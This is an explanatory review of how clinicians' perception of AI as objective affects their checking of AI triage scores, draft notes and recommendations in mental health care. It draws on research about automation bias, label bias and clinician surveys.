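# How perceived machine objectivity shapes clinicians' oversight of AI mental health advice

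## What clinicians are asked to check, and how checking can fail

Mental health services use artificial intelligence (AI) to write up therapy sessions, sort referrals, estimate risk and suggest treatments, usually with a clinician making the final decision. *Pragmatic AI-augmentation in mental healthcare* (Kellogg and Sadeh-Sharvit, 2022) describes the common arrangement, in which an expert reviews the system's output before it shapes a patient's treatment plan. Much of this software is decision support, which gives a clinician a summary, score, classification or recommendation but leaves the decision to the clinician. Laws, professional bodies and developers rely on the clinician's review to protect patients from the software's mistakes, so the protection depends on how likely the clinician is to notice them.

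### The output under review

The AI output that clinicians are most familiar with checking is the draft note. An AI scribe records or transcribes a session and turns it into a clinical summary, which the clinician reads, corrects and signs. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), reviews of scribes in healthcare found that the scribes leave things out, attribute statements to the wrong person and sometimes insert things nobody mentioned. None of the systems in those reviews was consistently free of errors. In a therapy note, for example, a scribe might record a patient's account of her brother's drinking as her own drinking history. The clinician was in the room and can check the draft against memory while the memory is still fresh.

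A triage category is harder to check in this way because the reviewer may never have met the patient. Triage software sorts new referrals by urgency, typically using a questionnaire and any existing records. A suicide-risk score comes from a statistical model fitted to past patients' records. It poses a further difficulty because the clinician receives a number or a band such as "low", often with little indication of how the model arrived at it. Treatment recommendations come from similar models, which match patients to treatments that seemed to help people with similar characteristics.

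Checking a drafted reply to a patient takes clinical judgment, even though it looks like clerical work. For example, a patient may write between appointments that she is "fine, just tired of everything", and the software may draft a warm reply about sleep. The clinician then has perhaps half a minute to decide whether to send a draft that may be faultlessly worded but miss what the patient meant.

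Clinicians review a chatbot's conversation after the advice has reached the patient, so they can find a bad answer and deal with its effects but cannot stop it. Some services run chatbots themselves, and some patients bring in transcripts from general-purpose products. Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students*, found that 44.6% of their respondents had patients or clients who used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text on request) for mental health purposes.

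### A single review

Denise, an invented patient, is a 58-year-old bus driver whose family doctor has referred her to a community mental health team for low mood. The team's triage software uses an online questionnaire, six years of the doctor's records and the transcript of a ten-minute telephone call. Denise's questionnaire score is in the mild range, and she ticked "not at all" for thoughts of being better off dead. Her records contain no self-harm or missed appointments. The software classifies her as "routine, low risk" and recommends guided self-help and a first appointment in eight weeks.

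Owen, the nurse who reviews the category, happened to meet Denise that morning when she dropped off a form. Her coat hung loose, her hair was unwashed, she was slow to answer, and she mentioned that she had given her dog to a neighbour. Owen also knows that professional drivers sometimes play down their symptoms for fear of losing their licences. The software received none of this information. According to Sentio, a training institute for therapists, an American Psychological Association article says that ChatGPT likewise cannot see that a patient looks frail or has not showered in days.

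Owen's information is also incomplete. He saw Denise for four minutes, possibly on a bad morning, and has only skimmed the records that the software processed in full. He can accept the category, change it (for example, by keeping the self-help plan but phoning her today), or reject it and start a fresh assessment. Accepting takes one click, but changing or rejecting it requires him to type a reason and spend an hour he had promised to someone else.

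That difference in effort probably matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. This is a reason to look for the same pattern among clinicians, but labelling data is very different from assessing a patient, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for them.

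### Following the machine too far

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this definition, a clinician can show automation bias without misjudging the evidence, simply by no longer looking for it once the output arrives.

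Two kinds of error follow. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. Owen makes one if he puts Denise on the eight-week list because the category is "routine", despite what he saw that morning. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose the software also issues alerts about alcohol, and Denise's file shows none. Owen asked every new patient about drinking before the software came in, but now he waits for the alert, so he does not find out that Denise drinks half a bottle of vodka a night.

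Omission errors may be harder to notice, since the screen shows nothing to disagree with. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, reports that automation bias seems strongest when the system classifies a case as normal. According to the review, people catch the fewest errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. All of these conditions could easily be present when a clinician reads a "low risk" label on a Friday afternoon.

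*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) measured both kinds of error in an experiment where participants wrote prescriptions with the help of computer alerts. The experimenters controlled whether the alerts were right. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to issue an alert it should have, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who worked without decision support. A tool can therefore improve a clinician's work overall and still make it worse than it would be without the tool in the cases where the tool fails, which are the cases a review exists to catch.

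### Too little weight, too much weight

Clinicians can also show algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than equally good human advice. Owen would show it if the software marked Denise as urgent because of a pattern in her records that he had no time to read, and he dismissed the warning although he would have acted on the same one from an equally accurate colleague. The idea owes much to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who cite an earlier analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. On those figures, a clinician who dismisses algorithms on principle will often reject the better forecast.

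Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports experiments in which lay people estimated quantities from an image and forecast song popularity and romantic attraction. They followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice less than the lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Results from the general public are therefore a poor guide to how clinicians respond to algorithmic advice.

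Psychologists often put a number on "weight". They ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask for a final estimate and compute

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it outright. If Owen first puts Denise's chance of a crisis in the next three months at 30%, sees the software's estimate of 10% and settles on 15%, the weight is (15 − 30) ÷ (10 − 30), or 0.75. If a colleague had offered the same 10% and Owen had moved only to 20%, the weight would be 0.5, and the difference between the two weights would be algorithm appreciation. The formula does not account for whether 10% was a good estimate. Algorithm appreciation is a mistake only if the software's advice deserves no more weight than the colleague's.

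Deference and override describe what a clinician does in a particular case, whereas aversion and appreciation describe how a person treats advice from one source compared with another. A clinician defers by adopting the system's answer in place of their own judgment, as when Owen thinks Denise looks seriously ill but sees the system's answer of "routine" and files her as routine. If he had assessed her and reached "routine" independently, he would be agreeing with the software, but the record would show the same click. A clinician overrides the system by rejecting or changing its advice, for instance by moving Denise to the urgent list. Overrides can be wrong too, and deferring to a correct system gives the patient the correct answer. Counting clicks and overrides therefore shows a service how often its clinicians depart from the software, but not whether they were right to do so.

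### Why mistakes are hard to see in mental health care

The prescribing experiment was possible because its designers knew which doses were dangerous. Mental health care seldom offers that certainty. A biopsy can settle a disagreement about a shadow on a scan, but no blood test or image can show Owen whether Denise has mild depression or severe depression that she is hiding. Van Zyl notes that symptoms in psychological practice rarely fit neat diagnostic categories. Two competent clinicians may interview the same person and reach different diagnoses, so a disagreement between a clinician and a machine does not by itself show which of them is wrong.

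Waiting to see how the patient does is not a reliable check either. An antidepressant takes weeks to work and a course of therapy takes months, and in that time patients change jobs, separate from partners or get better on their own. Outcomes are an especially poor check on suicide risk scores because attempts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 1,000 patients attempt suicide within a year and that a risk score labels 3 of those 5 as low risk. A clinician with 60 patients would then see one of these missed cases about every five and a half years. In between, the "low risk" label would look right nearly every time, so the clinician's own experience would give them good reason to trust it.

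High scores are just as hard to evaluate, because clinicians act on them. If a patient with a high score receives daily visits and comes to no harm, the score may have been a false alarm or the visits may have worked. Errors in notes are also hard to detect. Once the clinician signs the note, the brother's drinking becomes part of the patient's history, and the next clinician or piece of software treats it as fact. Fluent prose may make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that polished, assured language conveys more confidence than the content warrants, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

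### How many clinicians use AI

Vernmark and Andersson worked with the Swedish Psychological Association on the newest survey backed by a professional body. They analysed answers from 1,077 licensed psychologists, psychologists on internships and psychology students, collected in January and February 2026. Of the 990 who answered the question on use at work, 30.5% used generative AI daily or weekly. More than a third had never used it professionally. The most common professional use was looking things up, including checking facts. When psychologists check facts with a chatbot, no procedure requires anyone to check its answers. The respondents rated their competence with generative AI lower than their general digital skills.

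In a US survey by the American Psychological Association, 56% of psychologists used AI tools in their practices, up from 29% a year earlier, and nearly a third used them monthly (KPBS, 2025). The 56% includes any use, so it is compatible with the Swedish figure, which counts only frequent use. Vaile Wright, who directs the association's work on healthcare innovation, told KPBS, a public broadcaster, that most of the use was for emails, homework exercises for patients, help with reports and AI scribes.

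Psychiatrists answered similarly. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 members in the United States and Canada, conducted between January 10 and February 1, 2026. Forty per cent had not used AI in their practice, 20% used it for clinical notes and 12% for administrative tasks. In June, the association issued these figures for notes and administration to replace the 26% and 16% in its April press release, *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026). Use appears to be wider among doctors of all specialties. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally.

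All of these figures are self-reported, and the 2026 surveys closed in early February, so current use may well be higher. The figures suggest that mental health clinicians now see AI output more often as written text to sign than as a risk score to consider. Signing that text can feel like clerical work even when it contains a diagnosis.

Kellogg and Sadeh-Sharvit, one of whom works for a company in this market, suggest that clinicians may overestimate the technology because they believe it has better analytical abilities than people, and may then put less effort into the task themselves. This could happen with every kind of output. Perceived objectivity is a related belief, concerned more with fairness than skill, that a source judges without personal bias, mood or interest. A source can be objective in this sense and still be inaccurate. The software that filed Denise under "routine" had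 no mood or stake in the answer, but it was working from a form on which she had played down her symptoms. Clinicians may express a belief in the machine's objectivity in a survey, or show it in how they rate advice, without acting on it when a patient's care is at stake. Do clinicians still catch the machine's errors when they believe it is more objective than a person?

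## Why a machine can seem more objective than a clinician

### Four meanings of "objective"

Someone who calls a machine objective may mean that it is consistent, always giving the same answer to the same input, or that it is disinterested, with no mood, career or history with the patient. They may instead mean that it follows an explicit rule, which anyone could apply with the same result, or that it is accurate. Perceived objectivity is mostly a belief that the machine is disinterested, but people easily go on to assume that it is also accurate, and accuracy is what the patient needs.

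Some software lacks even the easier qualities. Denise's triage program would label her "routine" again tomorrow if it received the same file. A chatbot might label her differently, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and can give different advice to the same question. Many statistical models do apply a fixed formula, but it is too long for any clinician to work through.

Consistency should also mean giving the same answer when irrelevant details change. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) tested language models on everyday decisions in mental health care while varying the patient's stated gender, ethnicity or age. The models' average accuracy on triage questions was 8% higher for men than for women. On diagnosis questions, it was 5% higher for patients described as African American than for those described as White, so the differences did not follow a single familiar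 pattern of prejudice. Although none of the models had feelings about the patients, their accuracy still varied with the patient's stated demographics. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A consistent system that is systematically wrong

Suppose a clinic serves two groups, A and B. In each group, 100 patients report poor sleep, exhaustion and no interest in seeing friends, and 50 of them have depression. The clinic's doctors recorded the diagnosis for 40 of the 50 in group A but only 20 of the 50 in group B, perhaps because patients in group B talked mainly about physical pain. The doctors never recorded depression in anyone who did not have it.

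A developer now fits a model to these records, and the clinic offers a full assessment to anyone whose estimated chance of depression is 25% or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with these symptoms | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who have depression | 50 | 50 |
| Patients with depression on record | 40 | 20 |
| Model's estimate for the next such patient | 40% | 20% |
| Full assessment offered | Yes | No |

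The model is consistent, has no stake in the answer, and follows a short rule. But its estimates are too low by 10 percentage points for group A and by 30 for group B, and the clinic will not offer an assessment to any depressed patient in group B who has these symptoms. If the developer tests the model against the clinic's own records, the test will show no error, because the model predicts 20% for group B and the records also show 20%.

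Computer scientists call this label bias. A label is the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives medical underdiagnosis as one of the standard sources of this bias. Removing group membership from the data helps only if the model can't infer it from something else, such as a postcode or a first language. In the example, a model that could not tell the groups apart would estimate 60 in 200, or 30%, for everyone, and group B would get its assessments. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that tested this effect with medical images. The experimenters relabelled a quarter of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data and tested them on correct labels. The easier it was to tell the groups apart, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, while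 accuracy for the other group was mostly unaffected.

The invented clinic has a close real counterpart. In *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) analysed the records of 644,387 adults at American community health centres. Among patients who scored 26 or 27 out of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire, only 44.5% had a depression diagnosis on record. Tonge and Adams then trained one model to predict the clinicians' diagnoses and another to predict the patients' own severe scores. A recorded race of "White" was among the five most influential predictors of a clinician's diagnosis, but race was not among the top five for the patients' scores.

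A questionnaire score is not a diagnosis either, and both models found only a third of the cases or fewer. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of label changes what a model relies on than that the patients' label is the correct one. But developers rarely face this choice. Of 19 earlier studies that Tonge and Adams cite on predicting depression from health records, only one used patients' own reports.

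Similar errors occur outside depression. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (2025) describes a Welsh model for children in contact with social care that identified none of the Black children who had a diagnosis, although the test data included few such children. Developers can reduce the problem if they look for it. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (2024) describes models trained on depression screening results, which depend less on whether a clinician noticed the illness. These models missed a smaller share of cases among racial and ethnic minority patients than among White patients.

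Asking a second model may not expose the first one's error. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had language models fill in a 24-point depression questionnaire as if they were patients from various demographic groups, then compared the scores with a US national health survey. The models' scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every group with a benchmark. The choice of model made little difference, accounting for 1.5% of the variance in average scores, while the patient's demographic details accounted for 70.3%. Playing a patient is a different task from assessing one, but a clinician who found two of these models in agreement would learn little about whether they were right.

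### What the research on prediction supports

Some good evidence supports the belief in machine objectivity. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and in all but one the statistics did about as well or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the human judge. This body of research is the source of the 10% average advantage that Dietvorst and colleagues cite. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners, found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall, with an advantage of 13% in the most stringent set of comparisons.

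These studies compare two ways of combining information already collected. People are good at noticing things but less good at weighing a dozen of them consistently. Only Owen could have noticed Denise's loose coat, but if someone had recorded it in the file with everything else, a well-tested formula might have weighed it better than he did. Researchers had checked the formulas in these studies against a known outcome, so the findings lend no particular support to a chatbot's opinion of a patient.

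A formula that outperforms clinicians can still predict poorly. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (2021) quotes an earlier review of 17 suicide prediction models, which found that the models classified people well overall but had "near zero" accuracy in predicting an actual suicide. Because suicide is rare, a model can be right about nearly everyone by classifying nearly everyone as safe.

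Disagreement between clinicians gives another reason to want something steadier. Researchers usually measure it with kappa, which counts how often two clinicians agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians separately interview the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. If they assigned those diagnoses at random, they would both diagnose depression in about 9 patients and both rule it out in about 49, agreeing on 58. Instead, they both diagnose it in 15 and both rule it out in 55, agreeing on 70. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Although the clinicians agree on 70% of patients, the second diagnosed depression in only half of the 30 patients the first diagnosed with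 it.

Clinicians' agreement on depression was at almost exactly this level in the field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes how researchers at 11 academic centres randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis.

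| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites together | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 and 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

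Psychiatrists disagreed about how much reliability was enough. A commentary on the DSM-5 trials had called kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 "acceptable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter whose writers included two people who had run the field trial for the third edition, objected that their own trial had reached 0.66 overall. The two trials are hard to compare because the earlier one lumped many rare diagnoses into broad groups. But new criteria can't explain the result for depression. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* (2013), an editorial, noted that the definition of depression had not changed since the previous edition and called its reliability "obviously a problem".

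A fixed script probably makes diagnostic interviews more consistent, but considerable disagreement remains. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews*, pooled studies in which interviewers used a standardised set of questions, and found an average kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders. Some of the disagreement may arise because patients can describe the same month differently on different days, and some may come from the diagnostic categories. Software that starts from a patient's answers has both problems.

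Agreement is a form of consistency. The field trial report points out that diagnoses can be reliable without being valid, as when doctors agree that a patient has a fever but lack the other signs needed to identify the disease. The model in the invented clinic would give the same result every time it assessed the same patient in group B.

### Trust that comes before any test

People also trust machines for reasons unrelated to how well the machines perform. One is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that whatever comes from a machine is accurate, consistent and unbiased. In *Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019), 160 people booked a flight through either a machine agent or a human one. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine, but the difference came from those who already believed that machines are more secure and trustworthy.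 In a Penn State report on the work, Sundar explained that the type of agent made no difference to the others. He suggested that people may trust a machine because it does not gossip, and warned that whoever runs the machine can exploit that trust.

The experiment is better evidence that the shortcut exists than that it has influence in a clinic, because giving out a card number differs greatly from accepting a diagnosis. The shortcut can also include unfavorable views of machines. Yang and Sundar (2024), in a second paper titled *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure it, and the descriptions associated with the belief included "rigid" and "superfluous" as well as "expert" and "fair". Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does Distrust in Humans Predict Greater Trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive version, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from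 a negative version, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgments.

Which version comes to mind seems to depend partly on the task. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online experiments with about 1,400 people in total, then two field studies with more than 56,000. They also found that how objective a task seems is easy to change, and that people became more willing to use an algorithm for a task when it was made to seem more objective. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary for marketers, they explain that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where a human would rely on emotion or intuition.

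The pattern may not hold for every kind of judgment, or it may be fading as people get used to AI. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economics questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Neither Antoniou nor Castelo and colleagues set out to study clinicians.

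The wish for judgments free of personal interpretation is much older than computers. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison trace it to the nineteenth century, when the makers of scientific atlases began to distrust their own skill at choosing and drawing typical specimens. Under the new ideal, which Daston and Galison call mechanical objectivity, an instrument or fixed procedure should produce the image, and scientists should keep their own interpretation out of it. Their opening example is the physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as perfectly symmetrical. He corrected this mistake in the 1890s, when he managed to photograph the splashes and saw that they were irregular. But twentieth-century scientists found that X-rays and recordings of brain waves still needed interpretation, and many returned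 to trained judgment.

Theodore Porter, another historian, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts turn to numbers and strict rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. US Army engineers developed formal cost-benefit analysis while railways, utilities and rival agencies were attacking their dam projects. Victorian actuaries, whose position was more secure, told Parliament that no formula could replace their discretion. In Porter's account, numbers reassure people because they seem to leave officials less room for favouritism, and even inaccurate numbers can have this effect.

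### Why psychiatry pulls both ways

Psychiatry looks a lot like one of Porter's insecure professions. It depends heavily on what patients say about themselves, and its diagnoses are uncertain. In *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) observe that the rest of medicine has long considered it less rigorous for that reason, and they expect some clinicians to see AI as a cure for this uncertainty. Developers encourage that hope. *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (2024) describes current practice as "compromised by inherent subjectivity and potential biases" and presents "objective automated digital assessment tools" as a way to address this. The paper then examines such tools for unfairness, so "objective" is evidently not meant as a guarantee.

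The same features also make a machine look unfit for the work. If a diagnosis depends on what a patient will tell someone she trusts, and on how she sounds, it is the kind of task for which Castelo and colleagues found people unwilling to use an algorithm. Buhr, Fischer and colleagues (2025) heard both views in their interviews with German experts for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Research and Practice*, sometimes from the same psychiatrist.

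The way a task is described may decide whether clinicians see a machine as objective, since that impression is so easy to change. "Work out how Denise is coping" sounds like a conversation, while "Calculate Denise's 90-day risk" sounds like arithmetic, though both may require the same knowledge of Denise. Small details of a screen could matter too. In *A Multilevel Framework for AI Governance*, Choung, David and Seberger (2023) write that simple cues that a machine is at work are enough to make people think of accuracy, neutrality and lack of bias. An organisation can also give a system's output authority simply by delegating a decision to it, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. Its rules can add to that authority. A nurse who has to type a reason for every override, but never for an acceptance, can tell fairly clearly that the service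 regards the system's judgment as the normal one.

### From "less biased than I am" to "I should defer"

A conscientious clinician might decide to go with the software because they get tired and like some patients more than others, and the software does neither. They may well be right about that difference, but whether they should go with the software depends on the size of its own errors, which could be large even though it has no moods.

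Suppose a patient's chance of a crisis is really 30%, and five clinicians estimate it at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. On average, they are off by 12 percentage points. A system that always answers 22% is off by 8, so a service would do better to use it than to ask one of the five at random, even though it underestimates the risk every time. If the system always answered 15%, it would be off by 15 points, and asking a clinician at random would be better on average. Averaging the five clinicians' estimates gives exactly 30%, but averaging five answers from the system would still give 15%.

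The conclusion is therefore sound if someone has tested the system on similar patients, against an outcome that is more than another clinician's opinion, and found that it makes smaller errors than clinicians do with the same information. Meehl's research shows that this can happen, and when it does, a clinician who insists on their own view is likely to do harm. But services seldom have such a test for the tool they are using. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers rarely test models for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders outside the setting where they were developed.

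The reasoning fails when the system learned from people who share the clinician's blind spots. If a doctor suspects that she overlooks depression in patients from group B, a model trained on the notes of doctors who also overlooked it won't help her, and may persuade her to stop worrying when its output matches her judgment.

It also fails when the clinician has seen something the system has not. Meehl, who favored formulas, gave the classic example of a formula that may confidently predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Owen saw something similarly relevant in Denise, but worry about bias could lead him to disregard it if he told himself that her unwashed hair had prejudiced him. Reacting to a patient's appearance can be prejudice, but her appearance is a symptom when she has stopped looking after herself.

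Sometimes the system's output is correct but covers only part of the clinician's decision. McCradden and colleagues mention a tool that predicts which patients will stop taking an antidepressant. Clinicians thought it could be very useful, but whether a patient will keep taking a drug is only one factor in deciding whether to prescribe it. McCradden and colleagues also point out that bad explanations are hard to catch in psychiatry. If software reports a collapsed lung but highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see the mistake at once. If it attributes a high suicide risk to "history of suicidality", nobody can check whether that history has anything to do with how the patient is today.

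Software that deserves more trust than the clinician should usually have its advice weighted more heavily, but even a weight of 0.7 leaves room for the clinician's own judgment. Clinicians may nevertheless feel that anything less than full agreement is irresponsible. McCradden and colleagues suggest that some will see following the software as part of their duty to the patient, because its process seems impartial and therefore superior, and that others will fear a lawsuit if they depart from it. They imagine a patient who arrives at a psychiatric emergency department and asks for help with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model gives her a low priority, partly because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder in her file, and the staff send her back to her outpatient team. Clinicians can disagree about that diagnosis. In the field trials, two clinicians in Houston who interviewed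 the same patients agreed on it with a kappa of 0.34.

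## What mental health professionals say about AI's objectivity

### The hope for a less subjective assessment

Some clinicians say that their judgments are partly guesswork and that AI might improve on them. *Healthcare Professionals' perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health* (Auf, Nygren and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with Swedish psychologists, nurses and social workers who see patients aged 18 to 30 outside specialist psychiatry. One psychologist called deciding whether a patient needs four sessions or eight "a random choice based on my previous experience". Another liked the idea of working out with an AI how soon to see a patient again, because then "it's not just my gut feeling we're using here".

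The paper's abstract gives 16 participants, but its methods section lists 15. The interviews ran from October 2020 to February 2023, so most probably took place before ChatGPT came out in late November 2022. The interviewers asked about attitudes to AI as a support for clinical decisions, but had no set question about objectivity. Auf and colleagues sorted the answers under 23 elements of shared decision-making, a model of how clinicians and patients decide together. One of those elements is "unbiased information", so the heading came from the model. The only remark they quote under it is the one about four sessions or eight, in which the psychologist was complaining about guesswork, not prejudice.

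American doctors expressed similar hopes in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family physicians from one health system between February and April 2022. The doctors discussed invented cases in which AI tools helped choose a drug from genetic data, delivered therapy through a chatbot, listed possible diagnoses with risk scores, or picked out patients at risk of suicide. One psychiatrist thought the diagnostic tool would help doctors "overcome the shortsightedness that we inherently have".

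A family physician in the same study had a more tactical use for the machine. Pointing to a warning on the screen could persuade a reluctant patient that "it's not just me telling them that I have this idea". Porter's engineers used numbers in much the same way, to make a judgment look less personal. A doctor can do this without believing the software is objective, as long as the patient believes it is.

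The most direct comparison between a machine and clinicians comes from interviews in Denmark. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online therapy clinic, but does not give the year of the interviews. Each psychologist tried a prototype that uses questionnaire answers to estimate whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. One thought such a model might counter "prejudice or bias to some degree", and another hoped it would be "more sure than a person". A third worried about individual clinicians who give too much weight to one raised score, and added, "I don't have a fear that the algorithm is doing that."

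These psychologists worried little about bias in the model, because its training data came from their own clinic and seemed representative of its patients. But the model had learned to predict the treatments the clinic's psychologists chose, so like the model for groups A and B, it would also have learned any prejudice they shared. One of the five came close to this concern, saying they trusted the model more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me" but then wondering whether both might be wrong. Nobody had shown the group any figures for the model's accuracy. The interviewer had also designed the model, which may have made criticising it awkward.

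### The worry that AI is biased

Surveys give more prominence to the view that AI may be biased than to the view that it is objective. *Perceptions and Ethical Concerns Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Saini, Segu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 220 mental health professionals and trainees in California and New Jersey between October and December 2025. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the four statements about ethics, "AI may introduce bias in diagnosis or decision-making" had the highest average, at 3.81, just ahead of the statements on informed consent (3.76) and privacy (3.72). Because these averages are so close, the survey is better evidence that clinicians worry about bias than that bias is their greatest ethical concern.

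Bias was the second most common concern about AI among the 62 US clinicians surveyed between August and November 2024 for *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2026). Most were therapists or psychologists with a master's degree or a PhD, and none was a physician. From a list of possible concerns, 77% chose inaccurate outcomes or hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact) and 67% chose "hidden bias". In written comments, several said that AI misses cultural nuance and could misread patients because of their race or gender.

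The wording of these surveys probably tilts the results toward concern about bias, because they listed bias as a worry but did not list less bias as a benefit. Stephenson and colleagues' list of possible benefits covered workload, efficiency, data analysis and access to care, but not fairness or consistency. A clinician who considered AI less prejudiced than people could therefore say so only under "other" or in the comments. The favourable statements in the survey by Saini and colleagues also left out fairness and consistency.

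*Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) is the fullest overview, covering 35 studies from a May 2026 search. Several studies reported concern about biased algorithms and worse results for minority patients, but the concern was "not consistent across studies". Three studies in the review found that some clinicians expected AI to reduce bias. These were a survey of Nigerian psychiatrists and trainees, a study of primary care doctors who look after adolescents, and focus groups on eating disorder treatment. Auf and colleagues report the same hope in the Swedish interviews, which the review includes but does not cite on this point, so the hope may be somewhat more common than the review's count suggests.

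### Holding both views

Some clinicians believe both that AI can improve diagnostic accuracy and that it may introduce bias. In the survey by Saini and colleagues, 141 of the 220 respondents agreed or strongly agreed that AI may introduce bias, and 133 agreed or strongly agreed that it "can enhance diagnostic accuracy". These counts exceed the number of respondents by 54, so at least 54 people must have agreed with both statements. If the two answers were unrelated, about 85 people would be expected to agree with both.

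Clinicians who knew more about AI viewed it more favourably but also had more ethical concerns. Average agreement with the favourable statements rose from 3.19 among those unfamiliar with AI to 4.00 among the highly familiar, and average ethical concern rose from 3.48 to 4.13. Knowledge may make both the benefits and the dangers easier to see. But agreeing with a statement always raised the score, for both enthusiasm and concern, so people who tend to agree with any statement would produce the same pattern.

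An expert can consistently believe that AI is more objective than doctors and that it misses things they notice. Buhr and colleagues interviewed 15 German experts between September 2023 and September 2024, ten of them psychiatrists and nearly all of them full professors. One dementia specialist said that algorithms might do "much better" than doctors because they lack doctors' emotional preferences. The same specialist also said that a system can process only the data it receives, and so misses what a doctor senses through empathy.

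Another of the ten, a specialist in depression, wondered how to prevent "a nonsensical human intervention" if the AI's decision is better. On that view, the mistake to guard against is a human overriding the AI. The specialist is a leading researcher, so the remark may be weak evidence of what an ordinary clinician on a busy ward would think.

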